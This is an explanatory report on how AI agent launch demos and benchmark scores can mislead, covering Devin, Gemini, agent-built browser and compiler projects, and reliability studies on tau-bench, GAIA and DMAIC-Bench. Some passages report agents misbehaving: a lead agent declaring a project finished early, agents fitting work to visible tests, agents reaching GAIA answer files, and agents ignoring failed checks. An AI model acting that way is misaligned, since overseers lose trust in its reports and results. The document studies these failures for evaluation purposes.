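Devin became a useful product. Cognition's annualized revenue, including revenue from its code editor Windsurf, reached $492 million in May 2026. Forecasters would have been wrong to conclude from the Answer.AI test that Devin had no future, or to expect the 2024 product to perform as the Upwork video suggested.

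Whether Devin caught up with the video depends on what the video promised. By late 2025 Cognition described Devin as very good at clearly specified, checkable work that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours. It also admitted that Devin couldn't complete an ambiguous project on its own and usually did worse when users added instructions partway through. The "messy" freelance work in the 2024 description is this kind of ambiguous, changing work. The merge rates from 2026 show steady use on real code, but not whether Devin can now handle a vague request from a stranger.

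### Misleading without a false statement

Brown accused Cognition of stating something false about the Upwork job. A launch can give the wrong impression even when every statement in it is true, and the two cases show most of the ways this happens:

- The maker chooses the task. A commentator spotted the words "road damage" in the Upwork search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a particular kind of job. Another of Devin's seven examples was a solved problem from SWE-bench, where a randomly chosen problem would probably have ended in failure.
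- The maker chooses the take. Gemini sometimes lost track of the ball in the cup game, but a film needs only one run in which it didn't.
- Editing removes delays and dead ends. Google cut the seconds before each answer, and Cognition turned hours of work into a short video.
- People help off camera. Google supplied hints and worked examples, much as Tesla mapped its route in advance in 2016. Help of this kind is easy to miss because it can all happen before the filmed run begins.
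- The maker uses more computing than a customer would. It can run many copies of an agent in parallel and show the best result, or let one copy work for a day. The finished work looks the same whatever it cost.
- The maker doesn't say how many attempts it made. Without that number, a viewer can't correct for the choice of task or take.

Some of these choices are reasonable. Viewers don't want to watch an agent wait for a program to install, and a company has to pick some task to show. A caption giving the number of tasks tried, the number of runs and the time taken would let viewers enjoy the edited video and still judge the evidence. The last item on the list is therefore the most damaging omission and one of the easiest to fix.

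### The same selection in launch scores

A company can choose what to include in a table of benchmark scores, just as it can in a film, although the table looks more objective. At the Gemini launch, Google compared Gemini Ultra's score of 90.0% on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, with 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4, but the two models had taken the test in different ways. GPT-4 saw five example questions and then answered once. Gemini reasoned through each question 32 times and gave the most common answer if enough of the attempts agreed. When both models used the five-example method, Gemini Ultra scored 2.7 points below GPT-4, as The Decoder pointed out. Google had labeled the two methods, so the table was accurate, but a reader had to understand the labels to see that the comparison was uneven.

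Anthropic was more explicit when it launched Claude 4 in May 2025. It reported two scores for Claude Opus 4 on SWE-bench Verified, 72.5% and 79.4%. According to a note, Anthropic got the higher score by running several attempts in parallel, discarding those that broke the project's existing tests, and using another model to pick the best of the rest. The system had to choose one answer without seeing the hidden tests, so the higher score isn't pass@k. A customer could in principle get the same benefit by paying for the extra attempts and building a similar selection step. But the note didn't give the number of attempts, so readers couldn't work out what the extra 6.9 points would cost.

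Companies can also choose which model's score to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) examines this practice on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The votes determine each model's rating. Singh and colleagues found that some companies could test many private variants before a launch and publish only the score they liked. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

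Picking the highest of many scores raises the result even if all the variants are equally good, because each score comes from a limited number of votes and is partly luck. If 27 identical variants have ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 20 points above the true rating. With 10 variants the gain is about 15 points, and with one it is zero.

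Real variants aren't identical, so part of the winner's lead usually reflects a better model. Testing several versions and releasing the best is normal engineering. The problem is using the same votes to pick the winner and to report its score. A company can avoid this by testing the chosen version again with new votes and publishing only the second result.

### The makers' reply

Google's defenders argued that critics had misunderstood the Gemini film's purpose. Vinyals wrote that the prompts and outputs were real, though shortened, and that the film was made to inspire developers and "illustrates what the multimodal user experiences built with Gemini could look like". Sissie Hsiao, the Google vice president in charge of its chatbot, called the film "completely real" at a conference (Robison, 2023, *Google VP Sissie Hsiao*). Android Authority noted that Google had never described the film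 as a live demonstration.

The reply is partly convincing, because people don't expect an advertisement to be a controlled experiment, and Google published its prompts for anyone who wanted to check. Viewers can also understand a new kind of product much faster from a film than from a table. Cognition could defend its Devin launch in the same way, since it put a measured success rate on the same page as its examples.

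But the Gemini film had "hands-on" in its title, which usually means a trial of a working product. Windows Central's *Fake Gemini hands-on video shows Google's sleight of hand* made this objection, arguing that viewers expect a hands-on video of a phone to show how the phone really behaves. Google employees criticized the film too, and one complained that it made impressive results look unrealistically easy to get. Vinyals's phrase "could look like" describes a possible future product, while the film showed one that seemed to exist already. If a launch film is an illustration, a forecaster can use it to learn what the company hopes to build, but needs other evidence to estimate when the product will work and how often.

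## A web browser and a C compiler built by agents

In early 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, had agents write a web browser, and Anthropic had them write a C compiler. These demonstrations were much larger than a launch film. Both companies published the source code, so outsiders could build and test the programs.

### Cursor's browser

Cursor announced its browser, FastRender, on January 14, 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Cursor engineer Wilson Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had worked for close to a week and produced over a million lines of code in 1,000 files. Some agents planned and divided the work, and others carried it out. Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, posted that the browser "kind of works", and the post drew over 6 million views, according to Goldman (2026) in *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*.

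Accounts of the project's size differ. Lin later told Willison (2026) in the interview *Wilson Lin on FastRender* that about 2,000 agents were running at the peak. Truell put the code at more than 3 million lines. Code length is a poor measure of a browser. The browser engineer Oliver Medhurst pointed out that Servo and Ladybird, two open-source browser projects, do much more in about a million lines each (quoted in Briefly's *Cursor shows AI agents capable of shoddy code at scale*).

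Two days after the announcement, a programmer called embedding-shapes (2026), in *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence*, reported that the code didn't compile. Compiling it failed with 34 errors, and none of the last 100 saved versions compiled cleanly. Cursor had provided no build instructions. According to a forum discussion that embedding-shape started, another programmer got the browser running after two hours of repairs, but some pages took a minute to load.

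The errors were partly deliberate. Lin told Willison that requiring every version to compile would have held up the whole group, so Cursor let agents leave small errors for others to fix. That may be sensible while the agents are still working, but people who download a program need a version that runs.

Cursor soon published a repaired version with instructions. Willison (2026), commenting on *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, built this version and found that Google's homepage and his own blog were legible despite obvious glitches, such as a huge plus sign near the search button. JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, didn't run because an agent had switched it off while others were still working on that part.

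Truell had described the part that draws web pages as "from-scratch". On the forum Hacker News, nindalf and others listed existing libraries in the code, including Servo's components for reading web pages. The developer of Taffy, a layout library, added that FastRender used it for two modern layout methods. Lin, posting as wilsonzlin, replied that the agents could have written some of these parts themselves, and that he had begun removing them. He denied that the agents had only combined existing libraries, saying they had also worked on a JavaScript engine, older layout methods and the code that paints the page. The glitches are evidence for his account, since a browser built around a finished engine would probably not have them. The agents wrote much of the browser engine, but it was not entirely from scratch.

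The code would also be hard to maintain. Software Improvement Group's *We analyzed the code of Cursor's AI-built browser FastRender* (2026) rated the code's maintainability at 1.3 out of 5, among the worst 5% of systems the firm sees. It estimated that changes would take about four times as long as in a good codebase.

The critic embedding-shapes then tried the same task with one agent. In three days, the agent wrote 20,000 lines of code that could display web pages, using no outside Rust libraries (Willison 2026, *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch*). A basic browser therefore doesn't require thousands of agents. But a skilled programmer was directing this agent, while Cursor wanted to find out how far agents could get without guidance.

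### Anthropic's C compiler

A compiler translates code that people write into instructions a processor can run. In February 2026, Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* described how 16 agents using Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler for the programming language C. The agents worked in parallel for two weeks without internet access. They wrote 100,000 lines of code in the language Rust, using only its standard library. The work took nearly 2,000 sessions and cost just under $20,000.

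The compiler could build a working version of the Linux operating system for three families of processor. It also compiled the database programs SQLite and PostgreSQL and the game Doom, and passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Carlini listed its limits in the same post:

- It relied on GCC, a widely used compiler that people have developed since 1987, for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors.
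- Its assembler and linker, which turn the compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy. The demo video used GCC's instead.
- It failed to compile some projects.
- Its programs ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off.
- New features and fixes often broke things that had worked before.

Users soon found more faults. The example "hello world" program in the compiler's own instructions failed on some recent versions of Linux. According to *Fix #1* (figitaki, 2026), the compiler looked for certain files only where GCC versions 10 to 14 keep them.

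*CCC vs GCC* (2026) describes an attempt to build Linux. The compiler processed all 2,844 C files without an error, but linking them into one program failed. This doesn't contradict Carlini, because the tester used the compiler's own assembler for those files, while the demo video used GCC's.

The same tester compiled SQLite with the agents' compiler. The resulting program gave correct results but took over two hours to finish a job that took 10.3 seconds with unoptimized GCC, or 737 times as long. One query accounted for about 98% of the time, and without it the slowdown was roughly tenfold. The tester blamed slow code repeated about a billion times, but GCC's version finished that query in 0.047 seconds, which is too fast for a billion repetitions. GCC's version was probably using a shortcut that the slower one did not. A test that checks only the answer would not catch such a fault.

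The compiled code's speed varied a lot by program. Chips and Cheese's *Embracing AI with Claude's C Compiler* measured an average performance loss of more than 70% on eight standard workloads. Gnanasekaran's *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler* found, in a smaller test, that the code produced correct output and ran slightly faster than GCC's unoptimized code.

The most informative test used randomly generated programs. Regehr (2026), whose research group makes two program generators, cites early results in which the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from one generator and 5 of 101 from the other. He then had OpenAI's Codex fix 11 bugs, giving it only short failing examples and other compilers to compare against. Afterwards he ran about 200,000 tests with each generator and found no more mistranslations. By the rule of three, the repaired compiler's failure rate on each kind of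 program is probably below 1 in 67,000.

Regehr thought many programmers couldn't write such a capable compiler in six months, but he also thought it wasn't even a useful prototype for people who work on production compilers. These judgments are compatible because the difficulty of a project doesn't determine whether anyone should use the result.

### Tests as a guide for agents

Carlini spent most of his effort on the agents' environment, especially the tests. Agents work towards passing whatever tests they are given, so he wanted the tests to be nearly perfect. At first he could use existing test suites, which contain hundreds of separate tests, so each agent could choose a different failing one. Later, each agent worked on compiling a different open-source program.

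Linux was harder because it is one huge program. All 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's work. Carlini solved this by using GCC as a reference. His software compiled most of the Linux files, chosen at random, with GCC and the rest with the new compiler. If the resulting system worked, the new compiler had probably compiled its share correctly. If it failed, the software recompiled some of that share with GCC and tried again to narrow down the fault. Because the files were chosen at random, agents could find and fix different bugs at the same time.

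Cursor's agents also had guidance, since they could read the published web standards, compare screenshots with reference images, and use the Rust compiler to catch many mistakes. But matching one image is weak evidence that other pages render correctly, and Cursor didn't require the code to compile at all times.

Most work has no equivalent of GCC. A reference program exists only if someone has already built a program that does the same job, and a customer who has one usually doesn't need another, although rewriting an old system in a new language is an exception. A published standard also settles most questions about what a C program should do, while someone who orders a new website may not know what they want until they see it. Writing good tests for an ordinary office task could take longer than doing the task. So success with a compiler is weak evidence about work that is equally large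 but harder to check. *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler* (2026), about another compiler written by an agent, calls compiler correctness "in many ways an ideal context" for this kind of development.

Even a good test suite covers only part of what users need. Anthropic's compiler passed 99% of the tests in most suites but mistranslated 14% of the programs from one random generator, although such programs are deliberately awkward. It also failed to reject many invalid programs, according to Shape of Code's *Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (2026). Tests for these errors already exist, so Anthropic could have added them.

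*AgentSWE* (2026) found the same problem when coding agents had to build other agents to meet 25 sets of requirements and could see only some of the test cases. The coding agents often fitted their work to the visible cases and failed on requirements those cases left out. Showing them more cases changed the scores, but results on the hidden cases stayed low. By contrast, Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, looked for signs that an agent had tailored the Axon compiler to its small set of development tests and found none.

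### What one project can establish

Anthropic's compiler proves that in February 2026 agents could produce a working 100,000-line program for about $20,000 in model fees. That is useful for forecasters to know, and Carlini himself hadn't expected it to be possible so early in the year. But one success doesn't show how often similar attempts would succeed. Regehr's 400,000 tests don't answer that question either, because they measure only the reliability of one finished compiler.

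Both projects also came after less successful attempts. Carlini had set the same task for earlier Claude models. The first Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler, and Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. This history makes the result more useful because it shows how quickly models improved on one task. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes several scaffolds that failed. In one, 20 agents worked about as fast as one to three would because they kept waiting for each other. In another, the lead agent stopped work at random and declared the project finished before it was.

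People contributed to the final results by learning from these failures. Cursor's staff rewrote the instructions and redesigned the scaffold between runs, although Lin said that nobody steered the agents during a run. Goldman's headline nonetheless described the browser as the work of agents "with no human help". Carlini watched for mistakes and wrote new tests to prevent them. Near the end, when new features kept breaking old ones, he added stricter automatic checks. The $20,000 doesn't include his time. A company without such engineers might get much worse results from the same models.

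The companies differed most in what they disclosed at launch.

| | Cursor's browser | Anthropic's compiler |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Source code | Public, but it didn't compile | Public, but its example program failed on some systems |
| Cost | "Trillions of tokens", with no price | Just under $20,000, excluding staff time |
| Human intervention | Some failed designs described, but changes to the instructions explained only later | Work on tests and scaffold described |
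| Known failures | Little about the browser's faults | A list of specific limits |

Software Improvement Group cites an estimate that the browser used 10 to 20 trillion tokens, which would have cost several million dollars at list prices. If that is right, the browser cost at least a hundred times as much as the compiler. Anthropic's disclosure was better but incomplete because, as Shape of Code noted, the prompts weren't public. A careful reader of Carlini's post would have expected slow programs and trouble with linking, but not that the compiler would compile one random program in seven incorrectly.

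### Later projects

Another group has since repeated the general achievement, though not Carlini's exact experiment. *Persistent Recursive Worlds Enable Autonomous Software Evolution* (2026) describes agents that wrote a C compiler in Rust from scratch over 123.4 hours and 1,019 sessions. The compiler passed all 220 tests in one suite and 32 of 36 in another. This is good evidence that the result didn't depend on Anthropic's set-up. It doesn't confirm the most impressive part, compiling Linux, because the reported tests were much smaller. In November, *TinyMonOS* (2026) described an AI-written operating system built with an AI-written compiler.

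Separate successes still don't show how many similar projects failed. In *Zero2Repo*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) had agents build software projects from scratch and counted the failures. They tested 18 combinations of model and scaffold, and kept the acceptance tests hidden until the agent submitted its work. The best combination completed 15 of 17 projects. That is a high rate for whole projects, but with one run per project, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 64% to 99%. If every combination attempted all 17 projects, the success rate across all combinations was 44%.

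Yang and colleagues counted a project as complete only if it passed every hidden test. Of the 121 failed projects with a full set of test results, 95 passed at least 90% of the tests. Anthropic's compiler, with a 99% pass rate, would also have failed under this rule. Whether a project that close to passing is useful depends on how much work remains. Regehr needed only 11 fixes to remove the faults his tools could find, but he already had those tools.

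## Repeated trials, τ-bench and the Princeton reliability study

Yang and colleagues gave each agent one run per software project. That is enough to estimate a success rate, but testers have to repeat the same task to find out whether an agent that succeeded once would succeed again. Customer service suits repeated runs because the tasks are short and a computer can check the result. τ-bench, the benchmark for which Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, simulates the customers of an airline and an online shop.

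### A τ-bench task, step by step

In one airline task, a customer wants a one-way economy flight from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving after 11 am, with three checked bags and no travel insurance. A trial works like this:

1. The test software loads a database of flights, passengers and bookings. It gives the agent a written policy, with rules on matters such as refunds and change fees, and tools for reading and changing the database.
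2. A second language model plays the customer. It has a profile and a set of wishes that the agent can't see, and it reveals them in conversation.
3. The agent asks questions, looks up flights and checks the request against the policy.
4. The agent makes the booking with a tool that changes the database.
5. When the conversation ends, the software compares the database with the correct final state. The agent succeeds only if the two match.

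The final check needs no human judge, so a tester can easily repeat a task. But it doesn't cover the steps the agent took, and an agent that changes the right booking without verifying the customer's identity still passes.

In 2024, GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, succeeded on fewer than half of τ-bench's tasks on average. On the retail tasks, its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight trials, was below 25%.

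The newest scores here come from Princeton University, where Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models for *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* shows the results on a public dashboard. By mid-2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 79.5% of its trials on airline tasks. The dashboard's averages imply about 85% for the best model. Scores have improved since 2024 partly because the Princeton group left out almost half of the airline tasks.

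### Errors in the benchmark

The group left out 24 of the 50 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them in 2025. Some had a wrong answer key and others had ambiguous instructions.

These errors lower the success rate. GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting succeeded in 67.7% of trials on the 26 remaining tasks (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, clean)*) but in 51.6% on all 50 (Princeton's *GPT-5.2 (xhigh) on τ-bench (airline, original)*), so its success rate on the 24 faulty tasks was about 34%.

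The effect on consistency depends on the kind of error. If the answer key is wrong, an agent that does the right thing every time fails every time, so it looks perfectly consistent. If the instructions are ambiguous, the agent may choose a different reasonable reading in each run and so look less consistent. The second effect seems to have been larger for GPT-5.2. The dashboard's scores imply that all five of its runs had the same outcome on 14 of the 26 good tasks but only 8 of the 24 faulty ones. Across all the models, Rabanser and colleagues found no reliable change in consistency after removing the faulty tasks.

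Errors also make an agent look overconfident. If the answer key is wrong, an agent can solve a task correctly, report high confidence, and still be marked wrong. GPT-5.2's calibration score, which measures how well stated confidence matches results, was 0.81 on the good tasks and 0.68 on the full set.

### What the Princeton study measured

The 15 models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. The researchers tested them on the 26 airline tasks and on 165 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of questions that take several steps to answer. A GAIA task may require an agent to browse the web, run code or read a spreadsheet, and software checks the agent's short answer against a stored one.

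The study called for five runs of each task under normal conditions, followed by further runs under three kinds of disturbance:

- **Rewording.** GPT-4o rewrote each task five times in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. One version of a question about Paris read "population of capital of the country w/ eiffel tower?"
- **Faults.** Each tool call had a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout or a server error.
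- **Format changes.** The software renamed fields and changed how it displayed data. For example, a departure time of "14:00:00" became "2:00 PM".

After each task the agent rated its own confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o read through the records to look for broken rules.

Rabanser and colleagues took their four dimensions of reliability from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long treated reliability as more than average performance. They turned these dimensions into twelve metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better.

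| Dimension | Metric | How it works |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | (2p − 1)² for each task, where p is the share of runs that succeed, averaged over tasks |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | How similar the types of action are from run to run |
| Consistency | Order of actions | How similar the sequence of actions is from run to run |
| Consistency | Resources | How little cost and time vary from run to run |
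| Robustness | Faults, format changes and rewording (three metrics) | Success rate under the disturbance divided by the normal success rate, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | How closely stated confidence matches the actual success rate |
| Predictability | Discrimination | How often a successful trial has higher stated confidence than a failed one (0.5 is chance) |
| Predictability | Brier score | 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0 |
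| Safety | Compliance | Share of trials in which the agent broke no rules |
| Safety | Harm | 1 minus the average severity in trials with a violation (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

The overall reliability score is the average of the consistency, robustness and predictability scores. Only the Brier score counts towards predictability. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare disaster.

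This score doesn't measure how dependably an agent succeeds, which is what most people mean by reliability. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, that accuracy (their word for the success rate) concerns how often an agent fails, while reliability concerns the nature of those failures. Engineers traditionally define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a given time under given conditions. The Princeton group decided that this definition doesn't yet work for agents, because nobody has agreed on what counts as a failure or which conditions to assume.

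### Accuracy rose faster than reliability

Rabanser and colleagues mainly found that success rates rose a lot in two years while reliability scores rose only a little. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. They suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes steady behavior easier, while GAIA's open web gives an agent more ways to go wrong.

Three models show the trend on the airline tasks. The figures are from Princeton's *Claude 3 Haiku on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*.

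| | Claude 3 Haiku | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Release | March 2024 | December 2025 | April 2026 |
| Success rate | 20.5% | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Consistency | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Robustness | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Predictability | 0.38 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Safety | 0.55 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

With only 26 tasks, these numbers are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-5.5's success rate runs from about 65% to 94%.

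On GAIA, GPT-5.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and a reliability score of 0.79, according to Princeton's *Agent* page for the model. One of the 15 agents listed on Princeton's *Benchmark* page for GAIA had a higher reliability score, 0.82, but a success rate of 25.7%.

Some dimensions of reliability improved more than others. Agents tended to choose the same types of action across runs but in a different order. Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to approach a task. Calibration improved, but discrimination improved only on τ-bench, and on GAIA it got worse in some recent models. An agent's confidence can therefore match its overall success rate without indicating which tasks it will fail.

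Safety improved most clearly. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, found violations in 64% of Claude 3 Haiku's airline trials and in 6% of GPT-5.5's. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. But GPT-4o is an old model and may miss subtler mistakes by newer agents.

Most agents scored close to 1 for handling faults, but this part of the test was easier than a 20% fault rate suggests. In the researchers' published pseudocode, the test software retries a faulty call up to three times, with recovery chances of 30%, 50% and 70%. About one fault in ten would persist through all three retries, so an agent would get an error in only about 2% of its calls. An agent that made ten calls would have a 19% chance of getting any errors.

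Rewording caused more trouble, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues think that a slightly different reading of a question can lead an agent to run a completely different web search, whereas τ-bench gives it few valid actions to choose from.

*Consistency as a Testable Property* (Raj, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) found the reverse pattern in programming, data and tool-use tasks. Agents coped well with reworded instructions but often failed when the task's environment changed, probably because the changes were bigger than those in the Princeton test. The Princeton test altered the format of data, while one of Raj and colleagues' tests moved the description of a programming problem into a separate issue tracker that the agent had to search. An agent's robustness score depends heavily on which changes the tester chooses.

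### Does the consistency score measure what users need?

The outcome metric, (2p − 1)², treats success and failure alike.

| Share of runs that succeed | Outcome consistency |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.64 |
| 100% | 1.00 |

An agent that always fails a task gets a perfect outcome consistency score of 1, and if it improves to succeeding 80% of the time, its score falls to 0.36. This helps explain why weaker models can look as consistent as stronger ones. On GAIA, the weakest agent solved 12.9% of the tasks and tied for the highest outcome consistency, 0.84, while GPT-5.5 scored 0.60.

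The researchers chose this because they wanted a measure that doesn't rise automatically with the success rate. The measure is useful because predictable failures are easier to work around, but an agent that consistently fails to give refunds still doesn't help a customer who needs one.

Pass^k is closer to what the customer needs. The dashboard doesn't list it for these models, but its other figures are enough to estimate pass^3 to within a few tasks. GPT-5.5's success rate of 79.5% matches 62 successes in 78 trials, or three runs on each of 26 tasks. The paper describes five runs, but no whole number of successes in 130 trials gives 79.5%. With three runs, a task's consistency score is 1 if the outcomes all agree and 1/9 if they don't. GPT-5.5's average of 0.829 means that 21 tasks had the same outcome every time and 5 had mixed results. To reach 62 successes, it must have succeeded every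 time on 18 or 19 of the 26 tasks.

| Model | Successful trials | Tasks with the same outcome in all three runs | Tasks with three successes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 16 of 78 | 19 of 26 | 1 to 3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 47 of 78 | 20 of 26 | 12 or 13 |
| GPT-5.5 | 62 of 78 | 21 of 26 | 18 or 19 |

Consistency barely changed between Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-5.5, even though Haiku consistently failed most of the tasks and GPT-5.5 consistently completed most of them. A shop or airline would call this a large gain in reliability, and it matched the gain in the success rate.

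The evidence from GAIA is less favorable to the new models. GPT-5.5 had an outcome consistency of 0.60, so its results were mixed on at least about 40% of the tasks. Higher consistency is possible on open-ended work, since the most accurate agent on GAIA had a success rate of 79.2% and an outcome consistency of 0.84.

The predictability score has the opposite problem, because it can rise with the success rate even if an agent gets no better at judging when it is right. An agent that always reports 95% confidence would have a Brier score of 0.28 at Haiku's success rate and 0.81 at GPT-5.5's, only because it is right more often. GPT-5.5's actual score was 0.84. Predictability accounts for more than four-fifths of the difference between the two models' overall reliability scores, so much of that improvement may come from success rates rising closer to the confidence agents already reported.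 Rabanser and colleagues' charts support this reading, as every agent was still overconfident on τ-bench.

The finding therefore holds for the scores the researchers defined, and it is a useful warning that agents can succeed more often without improving in every other way. It doesn't show that agents have made little progress at completing the same task repeatedly.

### Other weaknesses of the study

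Each benchmark used a single scaffold. Bjarnason and colleagues' tests of Devstral-2 show how much the choice of scaffold can matter. Rabanser and colleagues plan to test commercial scaffolds such as Claude Code and Codex, which may well produce steadier agents.

The researchers set the temperature to 0 wherever they could, to remove the randomness of sampling. They note that this may overestimate reliability, since an agent may need a higher temperature to do its best work. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't let users set the temperature, so they ran with their default settings. The researchers therefore removed a source of randomness from most of the older models but not from many of the newer ones, which may have made progress look slower. The size and even the direction of this effect are uncertain, because Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues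 found that temperature 0 made one of their models less reliable.

An early version of the paper also had an error in its outcome consistency metric. The formula divided the variance between runs by the largest variance possible, but it calculated the first with a formula meant for estimating a wider population's variance from a small sample. For any task with mixed results, the ratio came out above 1 and the score was negative, which the software replaced with 0. A task with four successes in five runs got 0 instead of 0.36. Several readers noticed, and the final paper uses the corrected formula. The blog post's range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency predates the correction. On the current dashboard, averages over the two benchmarks run from 0.55 to 0.87. According to Princeton, the general trend has not changed.

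The group also found that agents could access GAIA's answers. The correct answer was in a file that the agent could open, some file paths revealed the benchmark's name, and agents sometimes went straight to websites that host the answers. The researchers blocked all three routes for the final version. They also fixed faults that had made agents fail, such as a missing component that broke every task with an Excel file. Differences between GAIA scores from before and after these repairs may therefore be due to changes in the test, which readers could mistake for changes in the agents.

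### Would enough capability solve the problem?

Rabanser and colleagues argue that, as long as agents are imperfect, it matters whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time or on different ones, even if the success rate is the same. They accept that a perfect agent would also be perfectly consistent, which could be a reason to work on capability and let reliability follow, but they reply that current agents are far from perfect.

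They also estimate that high-stakes work without supervision would need a success rate of 99.9% to 99.999%, or three to five nines, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it. A straight line through their early results would have reached perfect reliability in about three years. They reject that forecast because they expect each further nine to be as hard as the last, as Karpathy does for self-driving cars.

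The reply is right about agents with equal success rates. It is less convincing as a reason to expect slow progress, because the number of tasks GPT-5.5 completed every time rose along with its success rate. Ordinary capability gains may make agents much more reliable at work that doesn't require 99.9% success. But 79.5% on short airline tasks is still well below even 90%.

### Repeated runs on desktop software

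In their April 2026 computer-use study, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues also looked for ways to narrow the wide gap between what an agent can do once and what it can do every time. Besides clarifying the instructions, they added a simulated user that checked failed attempts and either said only that the attempt had failed or explained what was wrong. The agent could retry up to five times. The table gives pass^3, the share of tasks an agent solved in all three runs.

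| Setting | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Kimi 2.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original instructions | 45.4% | 61.2% | 35.7% |
| Clearer instructions | 57.6% | 67.3% | 38.2% |
| Retries after "failed" | 55.7% | 66.8% | 49.6% |
| Retries with an explanation | 63.2% | 70.6% | 63.4% |

Every model improved more when given an explanation than when told only that it had failed. With an explanation, Kimi matched a GPT-5 agent that had the same help, although Kimi had started well behind. The simulated user had information about how the result would be graded, so it was more like an attentive expert than a typical customer. A demo in which such a person helped off camera would provide little evidence of how the agent works alone.

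The researchers also had agents write a plan based on their earlier runs and follow it in later ones. After two rounds, GPT-5's pass^3 rose from 57.6% to 65.1%. Claude's fell from 67.3% to 63.2% after the first round and recovered only to 66.2% after the second.

### Repeated runs in late 2026

Newer models still have this problem on harder work. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, October 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-6-astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3. DMAIC stands for Define, Measure, Analyze, Improve and Control, the stages of a method that factories use to improve quality. In each of the benchmark's 97 tasks, an agent analyzes production data in several stages and writes a report.

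Each stage depends on earlier checks. If a measuring gauge is too inaccurate, for example, its measurements aren't worth analyzing, and the agent has to stop or take another route. The researchers made pairs of tasks that were identical up to such a decision, except that the data passed the check in one task and failed it in the other.

Each model attempted every task three times. Across models, pass@3 ranged from 23% to 37% and pass^3 from 10% to 29%. Even the best model failed all three attempts on 63% of the tasks, and the Princeton outcome metric would count those tasks as perfectly consistent. On the 18 tasks that required a change of route, 11 of the 13 models never succeeded in all three attempts at the same task.

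The paired tasks show why the scores were so low. The models made the right decision 92% of the time when the data passed the check, but only 19% of the time when the data failed it. Often the agent had calculated the warning sign correctly and carried on anyway. One of these agents would probably work well in a demo on clean data, and the audience couldn't tell from the demo how it handles bad data.

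The scoring was strict, however. An agent failed if it ran a forbidden analysis, even if its report ignored the result. Human experts read a sample of the reports and estimated that the reports relied on invalid evidence at 47% of the decisions where the agent should have stopped or changed course. That is still a serious failure rate for industrial work, but it is much lower than the 81% from the automatic scoring.

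Changing the instructions helped some models. When the researchers told agents that a justified stop counted as finishing the task, GPT-6-astra's correct decisions on failed checks rose from 23% to 79%. But its correct decisions on passed checks fell from 82% to 67%, because it now stopped too readily. None of the other 12 models got above 50% on failed checks.

### Agents that assist and agents that act alone

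An agent may be reliable enough for augmentation, where a person reviews its work before it takes effect, but not for automation, where its output is the final action. Rabanser and colleagues draw this distinction and argue that coding assistants spread widely despite their mistakes because programmers could reject bad suggestions. If an agent handles 1,000 customer requests a day and gets 90% right, a reviewer has to correct 100 drafts a day, and without a reviewer 100 customers get the wrong outcome.

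A Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages for one wrong answer from its chatbot. The chatbot had told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip, which was against the airline's policy. When the airline refused to pay, he took the case to the tribunal. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, but the tribunal held the company responsible.

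A human reviewer only helps if they actually check the work. Amplifying found no review record for most of Devin's merged code changes, which suggests that some agents described as assistants may in practice work alone. Checking a long analysis can also be nearly as much work as doing it.

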